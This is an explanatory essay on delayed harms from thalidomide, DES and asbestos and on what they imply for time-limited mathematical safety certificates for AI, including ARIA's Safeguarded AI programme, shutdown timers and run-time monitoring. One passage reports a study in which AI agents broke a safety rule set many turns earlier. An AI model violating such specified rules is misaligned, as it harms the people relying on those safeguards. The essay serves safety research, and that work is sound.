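# Delayed harms in drug, chemical and environmental regulation, and what they imply for time-bounded AI safety certificates

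## What is a delayed harm, and what does a time-bounded AI safety certificate promise?

A delayed harm is one that appears, or can first be recognised, after the period in which the product that causes it was tested or checked. For example, a trial that followed new smokers for a year would find a lot of coughing but almost no lung cancer, because the cancer usually takes decades to appear. This gap between an exposure and the harm it causes is called the latency. Long latency is one reason for a delay, but a harm with short latency can also go unrecognised for years. A drug that raises the rate of heart attacks may cause them within weeks, but because heart attacks are common anyway, no single one can be attributed to the drug.

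Harm can also keep appearing after exposure stops. Someone who quits smoking at fifty still has a higher risk of lung cancer than someone who never smoked. Committed harm is the illness that past exposure has yet to cause, and a later ban can't prevent it.

Governments have three main tools against harmful products. Premarket testing takes place before a product goes on sale, such as a clinical trial of a new blood-pressure pill. Post-market surveillance is the search for harms once people are using the product, for instance when doctors report suspected side effects to a medicines agency. A precautionary rule restricts a product because it could plausibly cause serious harm, even though nobody has yet proved that it does. For example, a government might ban a food colouring that gives rats tumours without waiting to find out whether it also causes tumours in people.

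Five products that companies sold widely before governments stopped them show how well these tools have worked. Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, caused severe limb defects in their babies, and the harm was discovered within about four years of the drug going on sale. Diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage, caused a rare cancer in some of those women's daughters years after their birth. Asbestos, a mineral fibre used for insulation, causes lung disease and cancer decades after people breathe it in, and governments knew of the danger long before they banned it. Leaded petrol put lead into the air wherever there was traffic and harmed children who showed no obvious sign of poisoning. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once the standard gases in refrigerators and spray cans, are not very toxic at ground level but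 destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere.

These cases are relevant to AI because some researchers want to give AI systems mathematical safety certificates that cover only a limited period, and a delayed harm can appear after that period ends.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of proposals that share three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the system meets the specification relative to the world model, and produces a proof or at least a bound on the probability of failure. One of the paper's examples is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Its world model relates molecular structures to disease, its specification rules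 out sequences that could help someone make a pathogen, and its verifier checks whether the risk from a given sequence stays below a conservative limit.

In the paper's appendix, π is the system's policy (its rule for choosing actions), m is the world model and ψ is the specification. The specification assigns to each pair of policy and world model a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range. The guarantee is connected to the real world only through the world model, m.

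Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing AI systems is not enough, because testers can miss serious failures and test results hold only while conditions stay the same. Suppose a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. That suggests a failure rate below one in a million miles, but the figure no longer applies if human drivers learn to drive more aggressively around such cars. Conditions drift further as time passes, so Dalrymple and colleagues think tests are especially weak support for guarantees that cover long periods.

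The certificate then depends on the world model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction and calls them "challenging to construct". Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of the field, that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, since errors in observation, memory or planning can still contribute to unsafe decisions. Even a perfect model of physics would leave gaps. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells that can't be deduced from physics alone.

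They also address the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, which seems right. They add that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would be evidence that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This is a decent argument about deliberate plans but a much weaker one about side effects, since people damaged the stratosphere with refrigerants without needing an accurate model of it.

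### Deploying a system for a limited time

The world model has less to predict if it only has to cover a limited period. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an operator could deploy an AI system for a finite period, after which it would shut down or move to a safe mode unless it had passed verification again. The safe mode is needed because switching off can itself be dangerous, as with the controller of a moving car. They also suggest that the operator monitor the system as it runs, and disable it if observations suggest that the world model is inaccurate.

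Shorter horizons also make verification easier. A language model picks each piece of text, or token, from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000, so there are about ten billion possible two-token sequences. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, concludes that tasks of a hundred actions or more cannot be checked exhaustively.

The idea is older than the 2024 paper. Kolly and Segerie explained an earlier version of Dalrymple's plan in a post that he proofread. They describe a "shutdown timer" that, during training, turns the system's reward negative if it hasn't stopped gracefully by a set time. A high-level system might get a week and the narrow systems under it a minute each. If the outcome is unsatisfactory when the time is up, the operators can restart all the software, but that doesn't undo what it has already done in the world. Kolly and Segerie report Dalrymple's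 hope that people could find specifications good enough to ensure safety for a few weeks, and they warn that relying on such a partial solution for decades could be risky.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to fund work of this kind through a programme called Safeguarded AI, directed by Dalrymple. In the programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) asked for methods to train AI policies with "domain-specific, finite-horizon safety guarantees". Each policy would have a backup, less capable but safe in a wider range of situations, that would take over whenever verification of the main policy failed. A typical certificate would state that if condition A holds at time t0, then the probability that condition B holds at time t1 lies within a certain range.

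In November 2025 the programme changed course. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had stopped choosing a team for the machine-learning part, which included the finite-horizon work. Frontier models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought many of the capabilities the team was meant to develop would soon arrive without its work. He had also come to think it more likely than not that he would select no team. ARIA moved the £18m earmarked for that work into general tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It later dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*.

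Nora Ammann has since taken over as director. Her revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, puts cybersecurity first and gives as a further reason for the change that a timely international agreement to run powerful AI only behind verified safeguards had become less likely. The finite-horizon goal does not reappear in it, although a controller with a run-time monitor and a certified backup remains as one possible application. Dalrymple sounded more pessimistic by January 2026, when, according to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, he told the *Guardian* that the science needed to rely on advanced AI systems was "just not likely to materialise in time". None of this refutes the finite-horizon idea. ARIA dropped this line of work before choosing anyone to carry it out, citing the speed of AI progress and the need to harden computer systems.

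### Two different time limits

A time-bounded certificate has a limited prediction horizon, a limited validity period, or both. The prediction horizon is how far into the future the safety guarantee covers the consequences of an action. The validity period is how long the certificate permits use before it needs renewal.

A certificate's prediction horizon and its validity period are easy to confuse. Dalrymple and colleagues use "time horizon" for both the period of deployment and the outputs that the verifier has to check, within a few lines of each other. But the two can vary independently: a certificate that lapses after a week might rest on a check of consequences twenty years ahead, and one that never lapses might rest on a check of only the next minute. In an ARIA certificate, the interval from t0 to t1 is a prediction horizon, and the rule that a system must pass verification again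 or shut down sets a validity period.

Suppose an AI system manages maintenance for a water company under a certificate valid for 365 days, and the verifier checks the consequences of each action for 30 days.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The certificate takes effect. |
| 10 | The system orders a new lining for the water pipes, after the verifier finds no violation in the next 30 days. |
| 40 | The prediction horizon for that order ends. |
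| 365 | The validity period ends, and the system goes into safe mode until it passes verification again. |
| 3,000 | The first customers fall ill from a chemical that the lining releases. |

The illness occurs after both limits. Renewal on day 365 might not help, because the verifier would examine what the system might do next and would have little reason to reopen an order from the previous year. Shutting the system down wouldn't help much either, since the lining would still be in the pipes. Even if engineers removed it the same day, customers who had drunk the water for most of a year would still carry the committed harm.

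The definition of guaranteed safe AI requires the world model to cover all potential future effects "relevant to the safety specification". If the specification covers 30 days, an illness on day 3,000 is not relevant to it, so a world model that leaves the illness out still meets the definition.

### What the bound guarantees

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula in a footnote for how much to trust a finite-horizon proof. If a proof shows that a policy meets its specification over n steps relative to the world model, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then the policy should meet the specification in the real world with probability at least (1−ε)^n.

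The proof holds for as long as the world behaves as the model describes. If the model has been right at every earlier step, the chance that it is right at the next one is at least 1−ε, so the chance that it is right for n steps in a row is at least (1−ε)ⁿ. If each step is a day and ε is 0.001, this bound is about 0.97 over 30 days, 0.69 over 365 days and 0.03 over 3,650 days, or ten years.

The formula gives only a lower bound on the probability that the system stays safe, so 0.03 does not mean that it will fail with probability 0.97. The model can be wrong about something harmless, and the policy may behave safely anyway. But a bound of 0.03 gives little assurance. To raise it to 0.99 over ten years, ε would have to be about 2.75 in a million per day, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish such a figure for a model of human bodies or markets.

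The multiplication also requires that ε cap the chance of an error at each step given that none has happened so far. If ε only caps the chance of error at each step taken by itself, the safe figure is 1−nε. That still gives 0.97 for 30 days, but it drops to 0.635 for a year and below zero for ten years, which guarantees nothing. An ε that is fair for the first week may also be too low for the tenth year. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with AI in robots and other physical machines, notes that prediction errors can accumulate as the planning horizon grows.

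*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that break a safety rule specified many turns earlier, without anyone trying to trick them. It reports that this happened at a rate of 11.5% with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. While Dalrymple and colleagues derive a lower bound on safety from an upper bound on the chance of error, this paper starts from a lower bound on the chance of a violation at each step, given none so far. It shows that if those bounds add up to infinity over an endless run, a violation is almost certain to happen eventually. A constant bound of 0.001 adds up to infinity. The sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on does too, which means that an agent that keeps getting safer can still be almost certain to fail if it improves too slowly.

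Shortening the horizon n from 365 days to 30 raises the floor from 0.69 to 0.97, because there are fewer occasions for the world model to be wrong. But twelve consecutive 30-day certificates cover 360 days, and their combined floor is 0.97 multiplied by itself twelve times, or about 0.70, roughly the same as for a single one-year certificate. Frequent renewal raises the yearly floor only if people learn something between renewals and correct the world model, which lowers ε.

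The formula covers steps 1 to n. A harm at step n+1 doesn't violate an n-step specification, so it doesn't lower the bound, however bad the harm is. With a 30-day horizon, the pipe lining passes at 0.97. It would pass at 1 if the world model were perfect for those 30 days. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* describes the general problem that an action with low immediate risk can lead to a state from which no safe continuation is feasible. A specification could try to exclude such states by requiring that a safe way forward still exists on day n. But someone would have to know which states have no safe way forward, and on day 40 nobody at the water company knows whether the pipes are in such a state.

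## Why did drug testing miss the harms of thalidomide and DES?

Doctors gave thalidomide and DES to pregnant women, and both drugs injured some of their children. Thalidomide's injuries were obvious at birth, while most of the girls harmed by DES looked healthy until their teens or later. Testing therefore missed the two drugs' harms for different reasons, and a longer test would have helped only with DES.

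### What Grünenthal tested

The German company Chemie Grünenthal first made thalidomide in 1954 and tested it on animals. *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil* (de Jesus, Santana and Leite, 2020) reports that the animals became sleepy, showed no ill effects the next day and rarely died even at high doses. In 1956 the company extrapolated these results to people. It printed leaflets recommending thalidomide for conditions including anxiety, poor concentration, premature ejaculation and tuberculosis. The leaflets also advocated its use by pregnant women. Sales began the following year and eventually spread to at least 46 countries.

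In Britain the distributor promoted thalidomide, especially for pregnant women, as a replacement for barbiturates, the standard sleeping pills of the time, which can kill in an overdose. Animal tests gave some support to the claim that thalidomide was safer in overdose, but the dose that kills an adult mouse doesn't show how a normal dose affects an embryo.

How thoroughly thalidomide was tested is still disputed. Markiewicz, Stirling and colleagues (2023) write in *Age-related changes in patients with upper limb thalidomide embryopathy* that routine screening in rodents gave acceptable results and that nobody screened the drug in humans before its approval. Vargesson (2015) notes in his history of the drug, *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis*, that Grünenthal maintains it followed the standards of the day. The tests these papers describe examined the animals that swallowed thalidomide, not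 their offspring.

Even a test on offspring could have missed thalidomide's harms. Mice, the usual laboratory animal, are less sensitive to the drug than rabbits and monkeys, for reasons that Vargesson still called unclear in 2015. If Grünenthal had bred from treated mice in 1956, it might well have seen healthy litters and concluded that the drug was safe in pregnancy. The same test in rabbits would probably have revealed the defects.

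Timing mattered too. Thalidomide damages an embryo if the mother takes it between about 20 and 36 days after conception, when the limbs, eyes and ears are forming. It probably does no such damage before or after. Doctors usually date a pregnancy from the last period, which puts the window between day 34 and day 50. If a woman had a 28-day cycle, her period would be six days late when the window opened. She might take thalidomide as a sleeping pill without knowing that she was pregnant or, if she did know, take it for morning sickness, which tends to begin around then.

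A trial could therefore have enrolled thousands of pregnant women and still have found no harm if all of them were past their second month. But when an embryo was exposed at the vulnerable stage, the limb defects were visible at birth. Birth comes about 266 days after conception, so this was roughly eight months after the mother took the pill.

### The warnings about thalidomide

The first documented malformation after exposure to thalidomide dates from 1956, before the drug went on sale, according to Coca, Coca-Asensio and Esteban Bueno (2022), in *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. By 1959 more reports of malformed newborns were emerging, but at first people missed or denied the connection to thalidomide.

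Doctors also noticed nerve damage in adults. Leslie Florence wrote to the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had taken thalidomide for between eight months and two years. Their feet tingled, and later their hands. They also had cold extremities, pale toes and leg cramps at night, and some were slightly unsteady. The symptoms subsided when they stopped taking the drug. This harm was also delayed, so a trial lasting a few weeks would have ended before the symptoms appeared.

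Reports of nerve damage also worried Frances Kelsey, the physician at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewing the application to sell thalidomide in the United States. She was concerned about possible effects in pregnancy too, and she held out for more data despite pressure to approve the drug. The FDA did not approve it at the time, and the country escaped the disaster.

Kelsey was right to wait because the nerve damage contradicted advertisements that called thalidomide completely safe, and she had no good evidence about its safety in pregnancy. She didn't have to predict the limb defects. *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)* (Van Robays, 2016) credits Taussig, an American heart specialist who campaigned against the drug. But Kelsey has the better claim to the credit, because Taussig first heard of the birth defects in January 1962, after Grünenthal had withdrawn thalidomide in Germany.

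The German physician Widukind Lenz raised his suspicions about thalidomide at a conference on 18 November 1961, and William McBride reached the same conclusion independently in Australia. The newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* ran the story on 26 November, and Grünenthal withdrew the drug the next day. The conference and the newspaper story are more likely causes of the withdrawal than Lenz's letter in the *Lancet*, which some historians credit. The letter, which described 52 malformed children whose mothers had taken thalidomide, did not come out until January 1962.

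British sales also stopped in November 1961, but Markiewicz and colleagues report that most of the affected British children were born between January 1959 and August 1962. The last of those births came nine months after sales stopped, to women who were already pregnant at the time. This is a fairly brief form of committed harm. A few more were born as late as May 1963, because people still had the tablets.

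Thalidomide is usually estimated to have injured about 10,000 children worldwide, though Vargesson says more than 10,000. He doubts anyone will ever know the true figure. Doctors gave out free samples, so nobody can count the women who took the drug, and many affected pregnancies probably ended in miscarriage or stillbirth. Britain alone had over 2,000 affected births, and about half of those babies died within months. The Spanish authorities denied for more than thirty years that the drug had been sold in Spain. They kept no register of victims, and estimates there range from 1,500 to 3,000.

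Doctors traced phocomelia to thalidomide within about four years of the drug's launch, largely because the condition is so unusual. The long bones of a limb are short or missing, so a hand may grow almost directly from the shoulder. Phocomelia is normally so rare that a handful of cases will make a doctor look for an explanation. A condition that hardly ever occurs without a particular exposure is called a signature disease. Miscarriages also reportedly increased while thalidomide was on sale, but miscarriage is common, so the drug might have stayed on the market for much longer if that had been its only effect.

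Four years is still a long time to recognise a harm visible at birth, and governments set up systems for reporting side effects soon afterwards. But even decades of trials in adults would not have revealed the birth defects, because those trials would not have examined children exposed in the womb.

### How DES came into use

Chemists first made DES in 1938, and doctors began giving it to pregnant women in the early 1940s. The main case for this use came from Olive Watkins Smith and George Smith in Boston, who believed that many pregnancies failed because the placenta made too little progesterone and other hormones, and that DES could correct the shortage. *Diethylstilbestrol in the prevention and treatment of complications of pregnancy* (Watkins Smith, 1948) analysed 632 treated pregnancies, including 219 with threatened miscarriage and 272 in which the aim was to prevent miscarriage.

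The following year the Smiths compared treated and untreated first-time mothers and reported fewer deaths among the treated mothers' babies. *DES clinical experiment (prevention of late pregnancy complications), 1949*, a summary of that work, adds that significantly more of the treated mothers' full-term babies weighed over eight pounds.

Arthur Herbst, the gynaecologist who linked DES to cancer, reports in *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Pregnancy Treatment* (Herbst, 2015) that the Boston hormone tests later turned out not to measure progesterone. The first examinations of newborns whose mothers had taken DES, he adds, found nothing wrong. Those examinations made DES look safe, although an examination at birth would have revealed thalidomide's harms immediately.

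### The Dieckmann trial

William Dieckmann of the University of Chicago thought that the Smiths had not used adequate controls (Warsh, 2023). With a grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), he ran the largest study of the question. In *Does the Administration of Diethylstilbestrol during Pregnancy have Therapeutic Value?*, Dieckmann, Davis and colleagues (1953) report giving 840 pregnant women DES in rising doses, on the schedule that the Smiths recommended, and another 806 identical tablets with no drug in them. The trial was double-blind, meaning that neither the women nor their doctors knew who was getting DES.

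In the comparison, DES did not reduce miscarriages, premature births or overdue births. Dieckmann and colleagues analysed women in their first pregnancy separately from women who had given birth before, then repeated the analysis after adjusting the groups to make them comparable with the Smiths' patients. Hoover, Hyer and colleagues (2011), in *Adverse Health Outcomes in Women Exposed In Utero to Diethylstilbestrol*, count four clinical trials from the early 1950s, none of which found evidence that the treatment worked.

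DES may have been harmful as well as ineffective. *Dangers of diethylstilboestrol* (1978) re-examined Dieckmann's published figures and concluded that the women on DES had significantly more miscarriages, premature births and newborn deaths. If that is right, a sign of harm had been in print for 25 years before anyone pointed it out.

*Birth Outcomes in DES Children and Grandchildren* gives the idea some support. This French study covered 74 women who each had children before, during and after their treatment. The premature birth rate rose from 2.7% before treatment to 14.9% during it. But it was 10.8% afterwards, so the drug may not explain the whole increase.

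### Why did doctors keep prescribing it?

Doctors used DES less after the trials, but they didn't stop. Estimates of how many American women took it in pregnancy range from 500,000 to 4 million. The low figure is based on at least 20,000 exposed babies a year, a rate Warsh describes as conservative. At that rate, about 360,000 of the exposures would have come in the 18 years between Dieckmann's paper and 1971, when the FDA warned against using DES in pregnancy.

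The reasons are not well documented, but Herbst gives some. One is a scientific objection to the Chicago trial. Dieckmann had enrolled healthy pregnant women, whereas the Boston patients had a history of bleeding or repeated miscarriage. A treatment for a hormone deficiency might help women who have the deficiency even if it does nothing for those who don't.

This was a reasonable objection to applying the trial's results to high-risk patients, but it did not justify giving DES to everyone else. The Smiths had themselves claimed in 1949 that DES benefited first-time mothers, whom the Chicago trial tested directly. Settling the objection would have required a follow-up trial in high-risk women. Without one, the doctors who kept prescribing DES were relying on the weaker studies.

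Herbst also mentions that doctors who treat infertility and pregnancy loss are under pressure to offer something that might work. If a woman who has lost three pregnancies takes DES and then has a healthy baby, both she and her doctor are likely to credit the drug. Herbst calls the Boston research "the best (but faulty) scientific evidence available at the time". That is too generous for the years after 1953, when a better study contradicted the Boston research.

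### Herbst's case-control study

In the late 1960s, doctors in Boston saw eight young women, aged 15 to 22, with adenocarcinoma of the vagina. Most of the tumours were clear cell, a type that was rare even in older women. "None of us had heard of it in young people," Herbst recalled in UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga*.

Herbst and his colleagues ran a case-control study, which compares the histories of people who have a disease (the cases) with those of similar people who don't (the controls). They used four controls for each of the eight cases and, with the mothers' help, looked for differences in the pregnancies. Hoover (2011) showed the following counts in a talk to the US National Cancer Advisory Board.

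| | Mother took DES | Mother did not take DES |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 7 | 1 |
| Controls | 0 | 32 |

Chance is a very poor explanation for this table, even though the study included only forty women. There are 18,643,560 ways to pick seven women out of forty, and only eight of them draw all seven from the eight cases. If DES had nothing to do with the cancer, the probability of a result this lopsided would be about one in 2.3 million.

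The paper appeared in April 1971. In November, about thirty years after doctors began using DES in pregnancy, the FDA told them in its drug bulletin not to. As with thalidomide, the harm was discovered because the drug caused a disease rarely seen otherwise.

### How large was the risk, and when did it appear?

A case-control study can link an exposure to a disease without showing how many exposed people will get it. Later research put the risk of clear cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina or cervix at about one in 1,000 daughters of women who took DES. *Clear Cell Adenocarcinoma of Uterine Cervix* cites an estimate of 1.6 per 1,000 by age 39. The women who took DES in Dieckmann's trial had only about 400 daughters, so even following every daughter to adulthood would more likely than not have found no cases.

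The average age at diagnosis was 19, but the risk continues after youth. A registry Herbst helped set up has collected more than 700 cases, about two thirds of them in women with a known exposure to DES, and the oldest exposed patient was 62. Research on the registry found a peak at age 20 and a smaller one at 42. The later peak is hard to measure because fewer doctors reported cases after a US privacy law took effect in 2003, just as many of the daughters were reaching middle age.

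White, Weir and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women*, used national cancer records to compare women born between 1947 and 1971, when doctors most often prescribed DES, with women born earlier. Among those born in 1947–1971, they counted 186 cases at ages 45 to 49, against 57.5 expected from the older women's rates. They found no excess at ages 55 to 59, but at 60 to 64 they counted 112 cases against 62 expected.

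The ratio at 45 to 49 is 3.2, but its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 1.1 to 15.8. White and colleagues also had no record of whose mother took DES, only of when each woman was born. They point out that this could hide the true effect, since most women in the younger group were never exposed. But because DES reached only a small fraction of that generation, it could triple the rate for the whole generation only by raising the risk enormously in the women it did reach. Some of the excess therefore probably has another cause.

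### The more common harms

DES became notorious for causing clear cell adenocarcinoma, but most of the harm it did took other forms. Hoover and colleagues combined three long-running studies, covering 4,653 women exposed to DES before birth and 1,927 who were not. Four of the exposed women developed this cancer, compared with about 0.1 expected from national rates. The table gives the researchers' estimates for some other outcomes, up to age 45 for fertility and pregnancy problems and up to age 55 for the rest.

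| Outcome | Exposed | Unexposed |
|---|---|---|
| Premature delivery (among women who gave birth) | 53.3% | 17.8% |
| Infertility | 33.3% | 15.5% |
| Loss of a pregnancy in the second trimester (among women who had been pregnant) | 16.4% | 1.7% |
| Ectopic pregnancy (among women who had been pregnant) | 14.6% | 2.9% |
| Precancerous changes in the cervix | 6.9% | 3.4% |
| Breast cancer at 40 or older | 3.9% | 2.2% |
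| Clear cell adenocarcinoma | 0.1% | no cases |

Infertility was 17.8 percentage points more common in daughters exposed to DES in the womb than in unexposed women, a difference well over a hundred times the risk of the cancer. But infertility has many causes, and a doctor treating an infertile woman of thirty would have had little reason to ask what her mother had taken. Researchers followed the daughters because of the rare cancer, and the follow-up then uncovered the more common problems.

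The Dieckmann trial helps separate the effects of DES from those of the mothers' own difficulties. Women often received DES because they had trouble carrying a pregnancy, and their daughters might have inherited that trouble. But 363 of the exposed women in the combined study were daughters of women who took DES only because the trial assigned it to them. The results were similar in all three groups of daughters, except that the size of the effect on ectopic pregnancy varied.

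Most of the risks were also higher in women with vaginal tissue changes that indicate an earlier or larger dose. Some of the outcomes were self-reported, and the breast cancer result is much less certain than the rest. Its hazard ratio, which compares the rates in the two groups, was 1.82, but the confidence interval went down to 1.04.

More recent research has added to the list of harms, though some remain uncertain. A National Cancer Institute fact sheet reports a 2021 study in which the daughters had about twice the usual risk of pancreatic cancer, but also a 2010 European study that found no increase in breast cancer. The sons are more likely to have undescended testes and cysts near the testicles. In 2015 Herbst wrote that nobody had demonstrated a higher risk of cancer in the sons. In *Benign and Malignant Outcomes in the Offspring of Females Exposed In Utero* (2024), Titus, Hatch and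 colleagues cited studies, including a pooled analysis, that indicated more testicular cancer.

Titus and colleagues surveyed 964 granddaughters of women who had taken DES and 529 granddaughters of women who hadn't, and found no increase in cancer overall (hazard ratio 0.83, interval 0.36 to 1.90). They also asked the mothers about more than 8,000 grandchildren of both sexes and again found little sign of an effect. But 84% of the granddaughters were under 30 when they joined the study, so it may be too early to tell.

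DES may also cause harms other than cancer. The review *Effects of prenatal exposure to synthetic sex hormones on neurodevelopment* describes an American study of 47,450 participants that linked a grandmother's use of DES to attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in her grandchildren. Doctors began prescribing DES to pregnant women more than eighty years ago, and researchers are still working out whom it harmed.

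### Would the 1962 law have caught either drug?

In October 1962, the United States responded to thalidomide by adopting the Kefauver-Harris amendments to its drug law. Congress had required companies to test drugs for safety since 1938, after a liquid medicine containing a toxic solvent killed at least 107 people. According to Coca and colleagues, the 1962 amendments mainly added a procedure for authorising clinical trials and a requirement that companies show a drug worked before applying to sell it.

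Neither requiring proof that a drug worked nor official oversight of trials would clearly have exposed thalidomide's harms. The drug was an effective sedative and relieved nausea, so it could have passed a test of whether it worked. Doctors still use it, under strict controls, to treat multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and complications of leprosy. Official oversight of trials would have shown regulators the animal results earlier, but those results were reassuring.

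A requirement to test pregnant animals of several species would have had a much better chance of detecting thalidomide's harm. Vargesson reports that drug screening expanded after the disaster to include several species. But Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law by insisting on better evidence of safety.

The requirement to prove that a drug works fits the case of DES much better, though it would also have delayed useful drugs. A company applying after 1953 to sell DES for use in pregnancy would have had to explain four negative trials. Before that, the outcome would have depended on what officials accepted as proof. The Smiths' results convinced many doctors and might have convinced a regulator who didn't insist on a proper control group.

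The new law did not protect anyone from DES for years. The drug was already on sale when the amendments passed, and the FDA did not warn against its use in pregnancy until nine years later, after Herbst had found the cancers. Evidence that would have kept DES from being approved as a new drug was not enough to get it withdrawn.

### Could better tests have found the harms?

Drug testing could have found thalidomide's harm before 1957. A study that dosed a sensitive species, such as the rabbit, at the right stage of pregnancy and examined the offspring would have revealed it within months. In the terms used for AI certificates, a prediction horizon of nine months would have been long enough if the safety specification had covered embryos.

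Unlike thalidomide's birth defects, the cancers caused by DES appeared decades after exposure. A human trial would have had to follow thousands of exposed daughters for about twenty years to reach the first peak in cases, and for more than forty to reach the second. Animal tests might have given an earlier warning. NIH researchers later found reproductive and breast cancers in animals exposed to DES before birth, and a lifetime study of mice is feasible because they live only two or three years. But researchers would have had to think of keeping the offspring into old age, and then decide whether to believe the result. Mouse tests understate the danger of thalidomide, and nobody in the 1940s could have known that they would be a better guide to DES.

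Dieckmann did not know that DES caused cancer, but by 1953 he had shown that it did not help the women who took it. That was reason enough to stop prescribing it, because there was no benefit to justify even a small unknown risk to their children.

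## Why did asbestos stay in use after its dangers were known?

Britain did not ban asbestos completely until 1999, although a British factory inspector had reported in 1898 that the dust was injuring workers. Grünenthal, by contrast, withdrew thalidomide nine days after Widukind Lenz voiced his suspicions about the drug at a conference. The slow onset of asbestos cancers, which take decades to appear, partly explains the delay. But some workers were already visibly ill in 1898, and by 1964 researchers had linked asbestos to all three of its main fatal diseases.

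### How asbestos causes disease

Asbestos is a group of minerals made of thin, durable fibres. Industry used three main types: white (chrysotile), blue (crocidolite) and brown (amosite). Sawing asbestos insulation board or weaving asbestos cloth releases fibres fine enough to get deep into the lungs. The cells that normally clear dust can't break down the longer fibres, which stay in the lungs and irritate the tissue for years.

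Asbestosis is irreversible lung scarring caused by inhaling asbestos fibres, and it can be fatal. It usually follows heavy exposure, and symptoms typically start several decades later, according to the Health and Safety Executive's *Asbestos-related disease statistics, Great Britain 2026* (2026). People exposed in the dustiest early factories became ill sooner.

The fibres can also cause cancer, though much about how they do so remains unclear. Lung cancer typically appears 20 to 25 years after someone first breathes the dust. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, takes about 40 years on average to appear and usually kills within a year of the first symptoms. Most people who get asbestosis or lung cancer from asbestos have worked in the dust for ten years or more, but a few months can be enough to cause mesothelioma.

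The latencies for the two cancers come from Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). Both men took part in the history they describe, Gee as a trade union's safety adviser and Greenberg by helping to set up the first register of mesothelioma cases, so their dates and counts are easier to trust than their judgements about motive.

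### The first warnings and the 1931 rules

Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, listed asbestos work in 1898 among four dusty trades whose danger was easy to demonstrate. Doctors had already attributed some workers' lung injuries to the job, and a microscope showed that the dust particles were sharp and jagged. Deane also anticipated the mistaken argument that healthy veterans proved a trade safe. She wrote that every unhealthy trade has a few long-serving workers who seem to thrive on it, and that only comparative death statistics, which she had neither the time nor the means to collect, could show how many of their workmates had died.

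In 1906 a London physician, Montague Murray, told a government inquiry about a patient who had worked with asbestos for fourteen years. The man, aged 33, said he was the only one of ten people in his workroom still alive, but nobody checked his claim. Murray added that he had heard factories were now taking more trouble over dust, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases. That year a French inspector also reported about fifty deaths among women in asbestos textile work, but the report had little effect.

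The first proper health study came in 1930. E. R. A. Merewether, a medical inspector, and C. W. Price, a factory inspector, studied 363 asbestos workers and found that a quarter had asbestosis. Gee and Greenberg report that none of those employed for less than four years had the disease, compared with 66% of those employed for twenty years or more. The true figures were probably higher, because the study left out everyone who had already quit because of ill health.

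This time the government acted within a year. Its 1931 rules introduced the world's first dust controls, medical checks and compensation for asbestos workers. But they applied only to parts of the manufacturing process, not to the people who installed or removed the insulation. Inspectors brought two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968.

### The cancers

Doctors began reporting lung cancer in asbestos workers in the 1930s, and Germany started compensating workers for it in 1943. Ten years later Turner Brothers, which ran a large asbestos factory in Rochdale, asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study deaths among its workers. He found that those with at least twenty years of exposure had ten times the general population's risk of dying from lung cancer. The company's directors tried to suppress the result, but Doll published it in 1955.

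The British government then took about thirty years to make asbestos lung cancer eligible for compensation, and only for people who also had asbestosis. Part of the difficulty was that smoking also causes lung cancer, and no clinical sign shows which of the two caused a particular tumour. A later American study found that asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by five, smoking alone by ten, and the two together by more than fifty. The Health and Safety Executive's uncertain estimate is that asbestos may still cause over 2,000 lung cancer deaths a year in Britain, while the state compensation scheme recognised 85 new cases in 2024.

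Mesothelioma is much easier to trace because it is a signature disease. In 1955 a South African doctor, C. A. Sleggs, noticed several of these rare tumours around the asbestos mines and sent samples to a pathologist, J. C. Wagner. The two men toured the mining districts and asked the patients' families and colleagues where each patient had lived and worked. By Gee and Greenberg's count, they found earlier asbestos exposure in 45 of 47 cases. Some of the patients had only played on the mines' waste dumps as children.

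Wagner's 1960 study had no comparison group. Many healthy people in a mining district would also have breathed the dust, so finding exposure in 45 of 47 cases is weaker evidence than it seems. Later research supplied the missing comparison. In London, Molly Newhouse and Hilda Thompson examined 76 cases from hospital records and found that more than half of the patients had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did. A third of the others had lived within half a mile of a single asbestos factory.

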